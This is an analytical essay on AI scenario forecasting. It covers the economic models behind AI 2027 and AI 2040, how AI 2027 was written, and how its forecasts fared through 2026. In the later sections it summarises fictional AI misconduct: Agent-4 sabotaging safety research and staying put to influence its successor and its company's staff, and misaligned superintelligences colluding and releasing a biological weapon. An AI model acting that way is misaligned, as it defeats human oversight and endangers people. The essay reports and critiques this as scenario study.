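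Labour's share of income falls because automating a task moves all the pay for it to the owners of the machines, even if the machines are only slightly cheaper than people. Automating 27% of labour's work would by itself cut labour's share from 60% to 44%. But the automated tasks also become cheaper, and since tasks are poor substitutes for one another, the economy spends a smaller share of its income on them. Labour's share would settle at 49% if investors could add capital without limit. They can't add it that fast, so capital stays scarce, its net return rises from 6.5% to 8.3%, and labour ends up with 45%.

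AI does almost half of cognitive work, but cognitive employment falls by only 21.5% because, as in the firm of 100, demand for the work that people still do grows as the economy gets richer. Out of every 100 people in the labour force, about 13 fewer have cognitive jobs than in mid-2026, about five more work in other occupations, and about eight more are unemployed. Unemployment reaches 17.9% among cognitive workers and 11.9% overall, above the American peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

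The number of unemployed depends on how effectively laid-off workers can search for jobs in other occupations, such as an accountant looking for work as an electrician. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in normal times, searching outside one's own group of occupations is 17% as effective as searching within it. The extreme scenario lowers this to 4%. They have reasons for going below 17%, such as the difficulty of many people searching at once for jobs that don't exist yet, but the 4% itself is an assumption.

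It depends even more on pay. When demand for cognitive workers falls, employers can cut wages or cut jobs, and the model needs a number for how quickly wages give way. Korinek and colleagues assume that half of the gap between actual pay and the pay that would employ everyone closes each year. They also ran the extreme scenario with other speeds:

| How quickly cognitive pay adjusts | Cognitive pay in 2030, compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment |
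|---|---|---|
| At once | 42% lower | 2.6% |
| Half of the gap each year | 11.5% lower | 17.9% |
| A tenth of the gap each year | 2.8% higher | 24.0% |

AI does the same work in all three rows. The top row could be a novel about lawyers who all have jobs but can't pay their mortgages. The bottom row could be about a city where a quarter of the lawyers have no work and the rest are doing fine. Evidence on wages doesn't show which row is more realistic, because employers rarely cut the pay of people they keep, while people who change jobs often take large cuts.

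Workers outside the cognitive occupations do very well in this scenario, an outcome that stories about automation tend to miss. Their wages are 34% higher than without AI, because their work is now the scarce part of production. This result depends on robots not taking over physical work before 2030. The average wage is 9.7% higher, but it would be 9.2% lower if capital were much harder to add, and 30% higher if capital were unlimited.

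In the model, total labour income is almost exactly what it would have been without AI, and capital income is 81% higher. A transfer of about 9% of GDP, roughly the size of Social Security and Medicare together, would keep cognitive workers' incomes where they would have been without AI. A writer has to decide whether Congress passes such a transfer, since the model gives only its size.

### What the writer has to supply

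Korinek and colleagues list the forces they left out. Many of these are what a story about the period would be about.

| Left out of the model | What a story has to invent |
|---|---|
| Politics | Taxes, benefits, bans, strikes and elections |
| Falling demand | Unemployed people who stop spending, and the businesses that close as a result |
| Business cycles and financial disruption | A crash in AI shares, a credit crunch or a bailout |
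| Differences between workers, firms and regions | Who goes first, which towns suffer, and what happens to people over 50 |
| The cost of starting again | Lower pay for people who change occupation (in the model they earn the full wage of the new group at once) |
| Rapid progress in robotics | When AI reaches building sites, warehouses and care homes |
| Catastrophic risks | Any disaster that AI causes |

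The model's most important omission is probably a fall in demand. Its scenario has 15% growth and 12% unemployment in the same year. In a real economy, people who lose their jobs spend less, which puts other people out of work, but the model cannot produce this spiral. A writer who wants a depression would have to use a different growth figure. If the story keeps the 15%, it has to explain who is buying so much while so many people are out of work. The obvious buyers are owners of capital, who receive nearly all of the additional income.

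The model also doesn't include a research speedup like the one the AI Futures Model calculates. AI helps research only by growing the economy, which increases the research budget, and by 2030 this raises the stock of ideas by just 0.6%. Korinek and colleagues treat any gains from AI improving itself as already included in the productivity gain they assume for each task. They call their estimate of the effect of faster innovation a likely lower bound. A writer who combines the two models, with a lab that does research 25 times faster and an economy that responds, has to invent the connection between them. A superhuman researcher in the lab could quickly raise the share of tasks AI can do, but hospitals and law firms would still need time to adopt the AI.

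### Why GATE's economy grows faster

With default settings, growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year when 30% of tasks are automated. Growth passes 30% a year, the usual threshold for "explosive" growth, when automation reaches 50% to 70%. In the extreme scenario, AI affects 50% of tasks and does 30%, and growth is 15%. GATE's automation figure counts the tasks AI can do, so the 50% is a better match for it than the 30%. At 50% automation, GATE's growth is roughly twice as high as the extreme scenario's.

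Adoption explains part of the difference. In the extreme scenario, people still don't use AI on 40% of the occasions when they could, while GATE doesn't explicitly model how technology spreads through the economy. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that skeptics point to this omission.

A larger part comes from how much work AI does on the tasks it takes over. In the extreme scenario, AI roughly doubles productivity on each task. In GATE, the number of "digital workers" on automated tasks grows with computing power, so it can increase many times over. To see why this matters, suppose a simplified economy where all tasks are equally important, AI takes over 30% of them, people keep producing the same amount of the other 70%, and there is no other capital.

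| Output of the automated tasks | Total output at an elasticity of 0.5 | Total output at GATE's elasticity of about 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times as much | 20% higher | 22% higher |
| 100 times as much | 42% higher | 68% higher |
| Unlimited | 43% higher | 73% higher |

When AI only doubles the output of its tasks, the gain is nearly the same under either elasticity. The choice of elasticity starts to matter once AI labour is abundant, but even then the gain is limited. At an elasticity of 0.5, going from 100 times as much AI labour to an unlimited amount adds only one percentage point. Moving people from the automated tasks to the others would raise the limit, but only more automation would remove it.

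This ceiling is the core of the weak-links argument, which Jones and Tonetti (2026) develop in detail in *Past Automation and Future A.I*. If every task is essential and tasks substitute poorly for one another, output depends on the scarcest ones. Charles Jones, who worked on both this paper and the extreme scenario, gives an everyday example in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*. A desktop computer today has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

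Jones and Tonetti calculate from American economic history that if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, 87% of the productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 would not have happened. Better machines help only a little on tasks that machines already do, so most of the growth came from automating more tasks. They then simulate two futures. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, growth explodes and incomes become infinite in the model, but not until around 2060.

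Those dates deserve little trust. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT's Deep Research to measure which tasks firms had automated in each year, a step they call "heroic". Their results also changed considerably between drafts. In the January 2026 version, growth rose to at least 5% a year within 75 years in every scenario they considered. The March version still carries a warning that the numbers may change. The mechanism is more reliable than the dates because it requires only that tasks substitute poorly for one another.

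*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes the disagreement about growth largely to weak links. That explanation is only partly right for GATE, which also has weak links. Potlogea and Ho made them more limiting and were surprised that they still usually got large accelerations. The models differ more in how soon the remaining weak links are removed and how much people invest in removing them.

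GATE is also least realistic about investment. The model assumes a planner who wants to maximise the value of everyone's consumption over time and who, by default, knows how AI will develop. This planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about a quarter of the world's output. Potlogea and Ho compare this with OpenAI's $500 billion Stargate project and say they can't fully explain the gap. They also consider the model's default forecast of 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely.

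If GATE includes investors' uncertainty, benefits of research that developers can't capture, and workers who can't move between tasks, growth when 40% of tasks are automated falls to 12%. That is about as fast as the East Asian economies grew at their peak and slightly below the extreme scenario. It is probably the better GATE figure for a writer, although researchers who expect AI to improve itself rapidly through software alone would call it too low.

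Most mainstream estimates are far lower than either. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025) compares GATE's 30% with figures between 0.15% and 1.3% from the International Monetary Fund, the OECD and the Penn Wharton Budget Model. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from Jones's essay. Jones also helped write a scenario with 15% growth in 2030, but this does not contradict the essay, because the scenario works out what would follow from very fast adoption without predicting it.

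For a story, the weak links are more useful than the growth rate. An economy growing at 20% must be visibly adding power stations, chip factories and data centres, and something must be holding the rest back. If cheap AI designs ten times as many buildings, the drama comes from delays at the planning office and a shortage of bricklayers. A story with explosive growth and no scarcity leaves out the stage that takes up most of the period the models cover.

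### The economics of *AI 2040*

*AI 2040* goes much further than the extreme scenario. Its AIs match top human experts by the mid-2030s, and its economy also has robots. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, report that GDP grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33. Countries then agree to limit growth to one doubling a year, using tradable permits for computing power. By 2036–37 only 8% of Americans still have jobs. Everyone receives a "citizen's dividend", which according to *Introducing Plan A* starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million a year in 2035.

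In a footnote, the AI Futures Project attributes the 200-fold growth to "our economic model". Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, refers readers to a supplement on economics for the growth rates and the dividend.

But the model's growth figures already depend on part of the plot. According to the same footnote, output would grow even more without the limits on AI and robots that the world's governments negotiate. The writers invented this treaty and then calculated growth under it, whereas in most of *AI 2027* they started from a rate of progress and asked what people would do about it. A reader who finds the treaty implausible therefore can't keep the growth figures, which would be higher without it.

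Alexander gives the example of an American economy that grows by 150% a year while China's grows by 100%. The ratio between the two economies then grows by a factor of 1.25 each year, so after ten years the American economy would be about nine times larger relative to China's than at the start. Alexander argues that the larger country could then crush its rival, so the governments in the story confine AI-driven growth to special economic zones that all sides monitor. The ninefold change follows from the growth rates, but the zones are one possible response to it, and the governments could as easily have started a war.

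The dividend is harder to classify. It rises from $25,000 to $1.6 million in two years, a 64-fold increase. If the limit of one doubling a year already applies by then, output can grow only fourfold in those two years, so output growth alone can't explain the increase. Alexander says that the dividend is tied to the production of computing power, which may grow much faster than output, and that the dollar amounts are adjusted for extreme deflation. When the prices of most goods collapse, a sum in adjusted dollars can rise very quickly. The figure therefore isn't necessarily drift, but a writer who borrows the $1.6 million without the price adjustment could easily create some. A character who receives that sum can't necessarily buy a beach house, because the supply of beachfront land is limited.

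The employment figure can also be read in two ways. Perhaps 92% of Americans have no job because AI and robots do everything more cheaply, which would make the story about people nobody needs. Or perhaps they stopped working because they receive $1.6 million a year and employers would have to offer a great deal to keep them, which would make it about early retirement. Korinek and colleagues' model can't distinguish between the two because it fixes the size of the labour force in advance, so a writer has to choose one or show some of both.

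The rest of the story depends on politics. The AI Futures Project made the United States wise "by narrative fiat", in Alexander's words, but required other countries to behave believably. Voters approve the dividend partly because trustworthy AI forecasters persuade them that it will work. A writer could not predict this from an output curve or the share of tasks automated. Alexander calls the middle of the scenario a "pleasant fantasy" about the problems its authors would like genius-level AI to solve.

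James Pethokoukis, who writes a newsletter in favour of faster economic growth, objects to the economics in particular. Pethokoukis (2026) writes in *Superintelligence soon* that the economic argument "isn't great", even for readers who accept the technological one. He adapts a courtroom rule that lets jurors disregard all of a witness's testimony if the witness lied once. In his version, readers may treat a whole scenario as absurd if one of its key premises is plainly absurd.

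This goes too far, because an error in the growth model would not affect whether the plan for inspecting data centres is sound. It would seriously weaken everything that depends on abundance, including the dividend, voters' willingness to accept mass unemployment, and perhaps the governments' reasons for sharing the gains. A reader who doubts the 85% figure therefore has reason to doubt those parts too.

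Whether 85% growth is absurd depends mostly on robots. The extreme scenario reaches 15% by 2030 with no rapid progress in robotics and almost no effect from faster research, and *AI 2040* assumes much more of both. According to the weak-links argument, cognitive AI alone could not sustain 85% growth for long, because construction, mining and transport would soon hold back the rest of the economy. If robots could do that work and also build more robots, most of those constraints would disappear. Growth of 85% by 2032–33 would then require factories to produce robots in enormous numbers within about six years of *AI 2040*'s publication. That pace of production is the weakest part of the economic story and a better target for criticism than the growth rate itself.

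Rodriguez and Cox report that the authors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5% to 20% chance of happening. Even if it does happen, Kokotajlo thinks there is a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe. Some of the story's timing isn't based on a forecast. An intelligence explosion starts soon after governments hand some of their powers to AI in 2040, and Alexander says this timing is "just for narrative flow". He would let the AIs wait until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure the explosion was safe.

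## How AI 2027 was written and how much of it was invented

*AI 2027* was mostly written story first and forecasts second, although the accompanying figures and research supplements make it look the other way round. Its authors had a first draft more than a year before publication and finished their timelines and takeoff models near the end. Most of the plot came from their judgement of how people and companies would react.

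### From the first draft to publication

Eli Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Daniel Kokotajlo, who supplied the overall vision and much of the high-level narrative. Thomas Larsen joined around mid-year, and Romeo Dean worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Lifland told AXRP that many features of the first draft survived, though a lot changed.

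Kokotajlo and colleagues began AI 2027 with the period up to mid-2025, then repeatedly asked themselves "what would happen next" until they reached an ending. They then scrapped the draft and started again, which they say they did many times. They weren't trying to reach a particular ending. They first wrote the one in which AI kills almost everyone, and later added the slowdown as a second branch from roughly the same premises.

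In a story written this way, each event has to follow from the one before it but not necessarily from a curve. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 in February 2027. The President then authorises cyberattacks on China's leading AI company, the attacks do little damage, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. The compute forecast supplies one detail in this chain, that 40% of China's AI computing power sits inside a protected zone. AI 2027 bases the rest on its authors' judgment of how each side would respond.

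They tested those judgements in tabletop exercises, games in which people play the companies and governments. A session takes four hours, involves 8 to 14 players, and begins in April 2027 of the story, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has a stolen copy. According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, sometimes governments let the leading company take over, sometimes someone invades Taiwan, and a few sessions end in a world war. The project's website gives the number of exercises that informed the story as about 25 in one place and "more than a dozen" in another.

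The exercises are useful for finding reactions the authors hadn't thought of. They are much weaker evidence of how likely those reactions are, since the players have included AI researchers, journalists and congressional staff, who may not behave as a president would. They also can't test the story's events before April 2027, because every session starts in that month. The project chose it because it was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction".

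The team could easily adjust the compute forecast after putting it into the story, because changing the number of chips usually leaves the scenes intact. For the AI's goals, they listed several hypotheses, turned the list into a supplement, and based the story on the hypothesis they thought most likely. By the time they finished the timelines and takeoff models, changing the dates or pace would have meant rewriting much of the story, so they made few such changes.

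The takeoff model helped space out the milestones. For each step, the team estimated how long humans would need without AI's help and divided that time by the research speedup. A step that would take humans three years takes about seven months if AI makes the work five times as fast. In the finished story, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the superhuman AI researcher in August, the superintelligent AI researcher in November and artificial superintelligence in December.

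The team based the speedups on surveys and rough calculations. It had less evidence for the human-only times, which Lifland considers the method's biggest weakness. Nobody has observed, or is likely to observe, humans working alone from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher. Kokotajlo and colleagues thought the changes they placed in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, taking anywhere from about ten weeks to five years. The months in the chapter headings are therefore far more precise than the forecast.

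Scott Alexander, who rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging, argues in *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the supplements turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a serious contribution to debate. That fairly describes what readers can do with them. But the timelines supplement is mostly a defense of a date the authors already had, and readers who think the date came from it will trust the date too much.

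The rewriting also hid some disagreements within the team by presenting the disputed predictions as plain events. In the story, superintelligent AI transforms industry in about a year. Alexander compares this with the American conversion to war production in the 1940s, when Ford's Willow Run plant was producing a bomber every hour three years after the government first asked for it. He doubts that AI could cut three years to one, but deferred to the forecasters because his objection rested only on "vague heuristics". The team also debated whether AI could become more persuasive than any human, and "ended up weakly predicting it's possible".

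### Why the story kept 2027

When work on AI 2027 began, Kokotajlo's median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly what the AI Futures Model calls TED-AI) was 2027. By publication it was 2028, and Lifland's was around 2031. The story kept the 2027 date, partly because changing it would have been so much work.

The same thing happened with OpenBrain's lead over its rivals. In early 2024 OpenAI seemed to be ahead, so the authors gave one company a clear lead. They saw the race getting closer before publication, but kept the lead because changing it would have affected the whole story. Lifland thinks they could have foreseen the close race if they had realised that computing power would be spread among several companies.

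The authors also had a better reason to keep 2027, which was still among their most likely years even though their medians were later. The following invented forecast shows how both can be true:

| Year | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
| 2027 | 18% | 26% |
| 2028 | 15% | 41% |
| 2029 | 11% | 52% |
| 2030 | 9% | 61% |
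| 2031–2040 | 27% | 88% |
| Later or never | 12% | |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027. The median is 2029, the year the cumulative probability passes 50%. A forecaster who believed this table could honestly set a story in 2027 while giving a 74% chance that AGI would come later.

A story can use either date. The mode suits a writer who wants to show one of the likeliest versions of events, and the median suits a writer who wants readers to remember a date that is as likely to be too early as too late. The choice matters more when the date is in the title. Lifland told AXRP that the name contributed to people fixing on 2027, and that some were annoyed to learn it wasn't the authors' median. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website explaining the difference.

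A story that puts every milestone at its median date can also have a much slower takeoff than its forecaster expects. In the AXRP interview, Lifland's medians for the automated coder and AGI were about 2032 and 2035, three years apart, but his median for the gap between them was only about 15 months. The two can differ because medians don't generally add. Suppose each of two steps has a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, but both steps are short only 36% of the time, so the median for the two together is 11 years.

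The dates also depend on one another. Early automation of coding suggests that each gain in capability needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than people feared, so the later steps should also be short. A story that begins its takeoff in 2027 should therefore have a fast one, as *AI 2027* does. A writer who moved the start to 2035 but kept the nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence would be combining slow progress before the takeoff with fast progress during it.

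The argument for 2027 changed more than the date did. In 2024 Kokotajlo thought that AI was already good at most things apart from long tasks, and that companies had barely begun to train it for those. If he extrapolated any benchmark he knew of past 2027, AI reached the top score. The published timelines model relies mostly on METR's measurements of time horizon, but these came out only later, so they can't be why the authors chose 2027, though they could have led them to abandon it. In July 2025 the team corrected the model, which moved its median back by a year and a half, and the story again kept its date.

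### "Late 2026", claim by claim

Counting the claims in one short chapter, "Late 2026: AI Takes Some Jobs", gives a rough idea of how much of AI 2027 was invented. The count covers each claim in the main text that could be true or false independently of the others, and excludes rhetorical questions. The claims fall into the same three classes as before (read off, derived and invented), and any forecast or rule stated in the scenario or its notes can serve as a source.

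| Claim | Class | Nearest support |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals seem to be catching up with OpenBrain | Invented | An assumption that they are 3–9 months behind |
| OpenBrain releases Agent-1-mini | Invented | None |
| The release puts OpenBrain far ahead again | Invented | None |
| Agent-1-mini costs a tenth as much as Agent-1 | Derived | A stated trend in AI prices |
| It is easier to adapt to different uses | Invented | None |
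| Mainstream opinion now sees AI as the next big thing | Invented | None |
| People disagree about how big it will be | Invented | None |
| AI has started to take jobs | Invented | Progress in AI, but no rule for jobs |
| It has also created jobs | Invented | The same |
| The stock market has risen 30% in 2026 | Invented | None |
| OpenBrain, Nvidia and the most successful adopters of AI led the rise | Invented | Revenue forecasts, loosely |
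| The job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil | Invented | Progress in coding, but no rule for hiring |
| AI can do everything a computer science degree teaches | Invented | Progress in coding (borderline) |
| People who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal | Invented | None |
| Business gurus recommend familiarity with AI | Invented | None |
| Many people fear for their jobs | Invented | None |
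| 10,000 people protest in Washington | Invented | None |
| The defence department expands its contracts with OpenBrain | Invented | None |
| Bureaucracy slows down its use of the AI | Invented | None |

AI 2027 reads off none of the 19 claims, derives one and invents 18. Two of these classifications are debatable. The price of Agent-1-mini is counted as derived because a note elsewhere in the scenario says the price of a given AI capability falls about 50-fold a year. At that rate a price falls tenfold in about seven months, which fits the time between the releases of Agent-1 and Agent-1-mini. But the chapter doesn't cite this trend or claim that the two models are equally capable, so a stricter reader would call the price invented. A more generous reader would count the claim about computer science degrees as derived from the coding forecast. The number of derived claims could therefore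 be anywhere from zero to two.

One person classified the sentences, and another might classify them differently. The chapter also isn't typical, because it covers the economy and public opinion, which the team's models leave out. The March 2027 chapter would give a different result, since several of its main figures, such as the 200,000 copies of Agent-3, come with a calculation.

An invented claim can still be a good guess. In 2025, anyone who followed AI could have seen that it might hurt junior programmers before senior ones. But AI 2027 would have needed a rule for hiring to derive the turmoil in the junior job market. For example, if AI made junior programmers twice as productive and companies wanted 50% more of their work, companies would need a quarter fewer of them. A reader could dispute either number and see how changing it affects the size of the turmoil, which isn't possible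 with the phrase "in turmoil" alone.

Only three of the claims contain a number: the tenfold price cut, the 30% rise in the stock market and the 10,000 protesters. Others were almost certain to come true, such as the claim that people would disagree about how big AI will be. The wording of the defence claim differs between versions of the scenario. In the PDF, the department "quietly begins contracting OpenBrain directly", while on the website it is scaling up its contracts. No figure in the scenario depends on which version is right.

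The forecasts for the same period are in the panel beside the text. For 2026 it gives seven figures:

| | World or United States | OpenBrain |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the AI hardware in use | $1 trillion (world) | $200 billion |
| Peak power | 38 gigawatts (world) | 6 gigawatts |
| Share of US power capacity used for AI | 2.5%, or 33 gigawatts | |
| Revenue | | $35 billion |
| Spending on computing | | $40 billion |

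All seven restate the team's forecasts, so they count as read off. In this chapter, nearly everything in the prose is invented, and the quantitative forecasts are in the margin. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe the story up to the end of 2026 as "substantially more grounded" than what follows because they extended trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. Those trends justify more confidence in the panel, but little more in the protest or the stock market.

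The panel also implies events that *AI 2027* leaves out. OpenBrain spends $5 billion more on computing than it earns, even before paying its employees. Somebody must be covering the loss, and a writer working from the figures might have started the chapter with a tense meeting between the company and its investors. The prose mentions only OpenBrain's success with customers and on the stock market.

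The power figures may also drift slightly. In February 2027 the Chinese zone with 40% of the country's AI computing power draws 2 gigawatts, so China as a whole should draw about 5. Adding the 33 gigawatts in the United States gives 38, which is also the figure for the whole world, so nothing is left for Europe, the Gulf states or the rest of Asia. The Chinese figure is from slightly later and the authors may have rounded, so the remainder could be a little above zero, but still too small.

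### Errors in the model and disputes about its assumptions

Critics have found much larger problems in the timelines forecast. *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, 2025), by a computational physicist who writes under a pen name, examines the roughly 300 lines of code behind the forecast. Much of the critique concerns a curve on which each doubling of AI's time horizon takes less time than the last. The original model gave 45% of its weight to this curve, 45% to steady doubling and 10% to slower growth.

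On the faster curve, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes T months, an endless series of doublings takes

T × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = T / (1 − 0.9) = 10T

If the first doubling takes five months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the time horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, whether AI starts with tasks that take a minute or a day. The starting point therefore has surprisingly little effect. If a superhuman coder needs a horizon of 2,000 hours, AI that starts at four hours gets there in about 31 months, and AI that starts at 15 minutes gets there in about 37. If every doubling took five months, the weaker AI would get there 20 months after the stronger one, instead of six or seven.

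This is a serious weakness in a forecast that is supposed to depend on what AI can do now. The 10% matters a great deal, and Lifland told AXRP that he set it, with no range of uncertainty, because it seemed "roughly reasonable". Another reader, Peter Johnson, had pointed out problems with the model before titotal did. Lifland released a corrected version in June 2025, which titotal says answered some of the objections but not most of them.

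The replies mostly accept that the model has flaws but disagree about how much those flaws matter. *The practical value of flawed models* shares the doubts about the accelerating curve, and its author had set that curve's probability to about zero when trying out the code. *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* welcomes the substance of the critique but argues that titotal sometimes demands too close a match with past data. Lifland accepted some of the technical points but rejected nearly all of titotal's arguments against the value of the exercise.

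The main disagreement is about what past data can show. Lifland's argument that the time horizon must one day become infinite doesn't come from the historical trend, so a poor fit to that trend doesn't refute it. But the trend can't support a particular date for when that happens either. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested that someone with different intuitions could fit the same data and get 2045. Lifland answered that forecasters would have to rely on intuition in this way until they agreed on a better trend. Titotal's critique is strongest on this point, because it shows how much the 2027 date rested on judgement, which a reader looking at the graphs and code could easily miss.

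AI 2027 is mostly consistent with the team's original model. A superhuman coder in March 2027 was well within the model's range, and the scenes that follow fit with having one. Titotal objects that the model itself deserved little trust. The misdrawn graph of time horizons, however, did conflict with the model it was supposed to illustrate.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, objects that the story gives attackers the benefits of superintelligence and denies them to defenders. His objection doesn't fit the earlier chapters very well. In those chapters, a copy of Agent-1 that monitors network traffic detects the theft of Agent-2, though too late to stop it. China's protected zone withstands the American cyberattacks, and Agent-3 helps to catch Agent-4 sabotaging safety research.

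The objection fits the race ending much better. In that ending, superintelligence exists by the end of 2027 and uses a biological weapon against humanity in 2030. AI builds robots and factories on an enormous scale in the two years between, but nobody uses it to build defences that save the population.

The team's models have no variable for defence, so the scenario's numbers don't rule out such defences. But the lag in public models and the short takeoff make them harder to build. Alexander writes that the best openly available models are a year or two behind the leading companies, while the intelligence explosion takes only a year or two. So when the leading AI passes the human level, the public has something only somewhat better than the AI of 2025. If the explosion took five years, the public would have very capable AI before it ended and more time to use it. Buterin's objection is therefore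 partly a dispute about the speed of takeoff.

The dispute is also about whose side the AI is on. In the race ending, the American and Chinese governments both have superintelligence, but both systems are misaligned and make a deal with each other, so the AI that humans would ask to defend them is the attacker. This depends on there being very few leading AIs, one of the assumptions the authors already doubted when they published. Lifland told AXRP that with more companies at the frontier, people could probably use some AIs to watch for others that had gone rogue. He now expects a close race, which makes Buterin's objection stronger than it was in 2025.

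The authors are much less sure that AI would kill everyone than that humans would lose control. Lifland puts the chance that a misaligned AI would kill all humans at less than 50%, since keeping them alive would take very few of its resources. He considers human loss of control close to inevitable once governments and companies hand everything over to misaligned AI. A better defence against biological weapons would change what happens at the end of the race scenario, but the AI would still be in charge.

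### What invention is good for

Kokotajlo and colleagues invented much of AI 2027 on purpose. They compare their task to predicting how a third world war would go, which they call impossible but still worth attempting. They argue that writing out a full scenario makes people notice questions and connections they would otherwise miss.

The slowdown ending is the best example. The authors first tried to write one in which humanity survives even if a pause of two or three months isn't long enough to solve alignment. They couldn't make the international politics believable, so the published version relies on luck in several places. In a policy paper they could have just recommended that governments agree to a longer pause, but for a story they had to decide which government would propose it and why the other would believe the offer.

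The need for a specific plot also led AI 2027 to question the common idea that a misaligned AI would try to escape. Agent-4 stays where it is because escaping would cut it off from most of the world's computing power and might leave it unable to keep up with the AIs inside the companies. By staying, it can shape its successor and gain influence over the people who run OpenBrain. Readers can disagree with this reasoning only because the plot had to specify what Agent-4 does.

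*AI 2040* applied the method to a policy proposal, a use of stories sometimes called "scenario scrutiny". Before it came out, Lifland said that writing a scenario forced the team to work out what rules an international agreement would need and what each party would try to do. A proposal that sounds good in a sentence may fail once the writer has to decide who the inspectors would be and why the other side would let them in.

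The authors also wanted specific disagreement, so they offered to pay $100 for each error, at least $250 for changing their minds about an important forecast, and $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. *AI 2027* got much more attention than Lifland had expected, but he was disappointed by how few good scenarios people wrote in reply. He mentions one by Steven Veld, in which several companies compete closely and an AI arranges for China to steal it.

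Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, objects that the format makes a story look more coherent than it is. The way *AI 2027* was written supports his objection. Its scenes depended on one another so heavily that the authors kept assumptions they had begun to doubt, including the date and OpenBrain's large lead. The coherence that convinces readers was therefore one reason the story was out of date when it appeared.

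Gary Marcus's *The “AI 2027” Scenario* makes a harsher version of the complaint. Marcus is a longtime critic of claims about AI, and the *AI 2027* authors thank him for reviewing their text. He calls it a work of fiction and argues that it relies more on narrative technique than on forecasting. He is largely right about "Late 2026", where the authors invented nearly every claim in the prose. His criticism is less fair to the chapters that include calculations, and to the years of compute growth that the whole story relies on. Marcus still approves of the attempt to stir people into action.

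*AI 2027 as sci fi* makes better use of the same observation. It treats both of the project's scenarios as science fiction to find the assumptions the plot depends on. A reader can do this by removing one invention at a time. Removing the particular type of defence contract changes nothing else, and Alexander says that removing superhuman persuasion doesn't change much either. But if OpenBrain has three equal rivals, or if its AI has the goals its makers intended, most of the story after September 2027 has to be rewritten.

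Inventing details mostly benefits the people who write the scenario, or who rewrite it to disagree, because they find out which parts they can't make believable. Readers see only the version that worked, so Krier's objection applies mainly to them. To help readers, AI 2027 includes boxes that explain why its forecast becomes more uncertain after 2026 and again in October 2027, when it begins to rely on guesses about the strategy of AI more capable than any human. On the website these boxes sit within the chapters, but the PDF moves the 2026 explanation to an appendix, so someone who reads the PDF as a story can go from the stock market boom to the theft of Agent-2 without seeing that explanation.

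## How AI 2027's numbers and events fared in 2025 and 2026

Kokotajlo and colleagues were most confident in the part of *AI 2027* that runs to the end of 2026, and almost all of that period had passed by December 2026. Most of the story's numbers have lagged behind it, moving at about 60% to 90% of its pace, but most of the events in its early chapters happened roughly on time. The research speedup was among the numbers furthest behind until November 2026, when a new estimate put it ahead of the story.

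### How the authors measure pace

The AI Futures Project grades *AI 2027* with a "pace of progress" multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means real progress is as fast as in the story, and 0.5 means it is half as fast. The group also treats this as a forecasting method. It wrote down a detailed trajectory, later estimated how fast real progress was following it, and then stretched the rest of the trajectory to match.

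OpenAI was valued at $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, the leading company's valuation reaches $500 billion in June, two months later. OpenAI got there in October, after six months. By this rough measure, its valuation grew at about a third of the story's pace.

AI 2027's forecasts look much less accurate when judged by the change since publication than by the level reached. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score was 72% at publication, and the story expected it to rise 13 points to 85%. It rose 2.5 points to 74.5%, which is 88% of the forecast level but 19% of the forecast gain.

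The story's takeoff lasts from about January to December 2027, which is 21 to 32 months after publication. If events move at 65% of the story's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, so the takeoff would run from December 2027 to May 2029. The AI Futures Project gives almost the same range, late 2027 to mid-2029, but then moves it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because it expects companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly than they have so far.

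### The grades of February 2026

In February 2026 the group graded 15 numerical predictions about 2025. Averaging them within categories and then combining the categories put actual progress at 58% to 66% of the story's pace. Combining the 15 predictions directly gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

The results differ because seven of the 15 predictions concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule. If all seven had been exactly on pace, the other eight would have to average only 53% for the mean of all 15 to be 75%. Readers could easily think from the 75% figure that AI's abilities and its effects on the world had kept up better than they had.

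The AI Futures Project prefers the lower figures because it is less uncertain about how many chips companies will have than about how capable the AI they train on those chips will be. That seems right, since a company can install its chips on time and still train a disappointing model. But averaging by category gives a lot of weight to any category with only one or two predictions, and some of the grades are open to dispute.

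| Measure | In the story | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% | Well behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion at the end of 2025 | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
| Research speedup | Rises during 2025 | Ended 2025 about where the authors had originally thought it began | Behind |
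| Coding time horizon | Two versions, because of a misdrawn graph | Grew at 1.04 times the pace of the model's trajectory, or 0.66 times that of the graph | On pace or behind |
| Computing power | Grows steadily | Grew mostly as predicted | Mostly on pace |

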